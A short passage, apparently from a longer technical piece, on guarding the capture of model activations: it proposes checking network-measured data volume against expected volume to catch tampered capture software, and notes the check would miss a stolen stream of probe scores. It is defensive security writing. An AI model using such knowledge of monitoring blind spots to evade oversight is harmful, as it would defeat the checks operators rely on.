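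An intruder who replaces the capture software can get around that refusal, so the operator also needs a measurement that the server doesn't control, such as the amount of data it sends over the network. If the rules in force should produce 10 gigabytes of activations a day and the network equipment measures 400, someone has to explain the difference. Like the storage check available to Anthropic's EFS customers, this comparison works for raw activations but would miss a stolen stream of probe scores.
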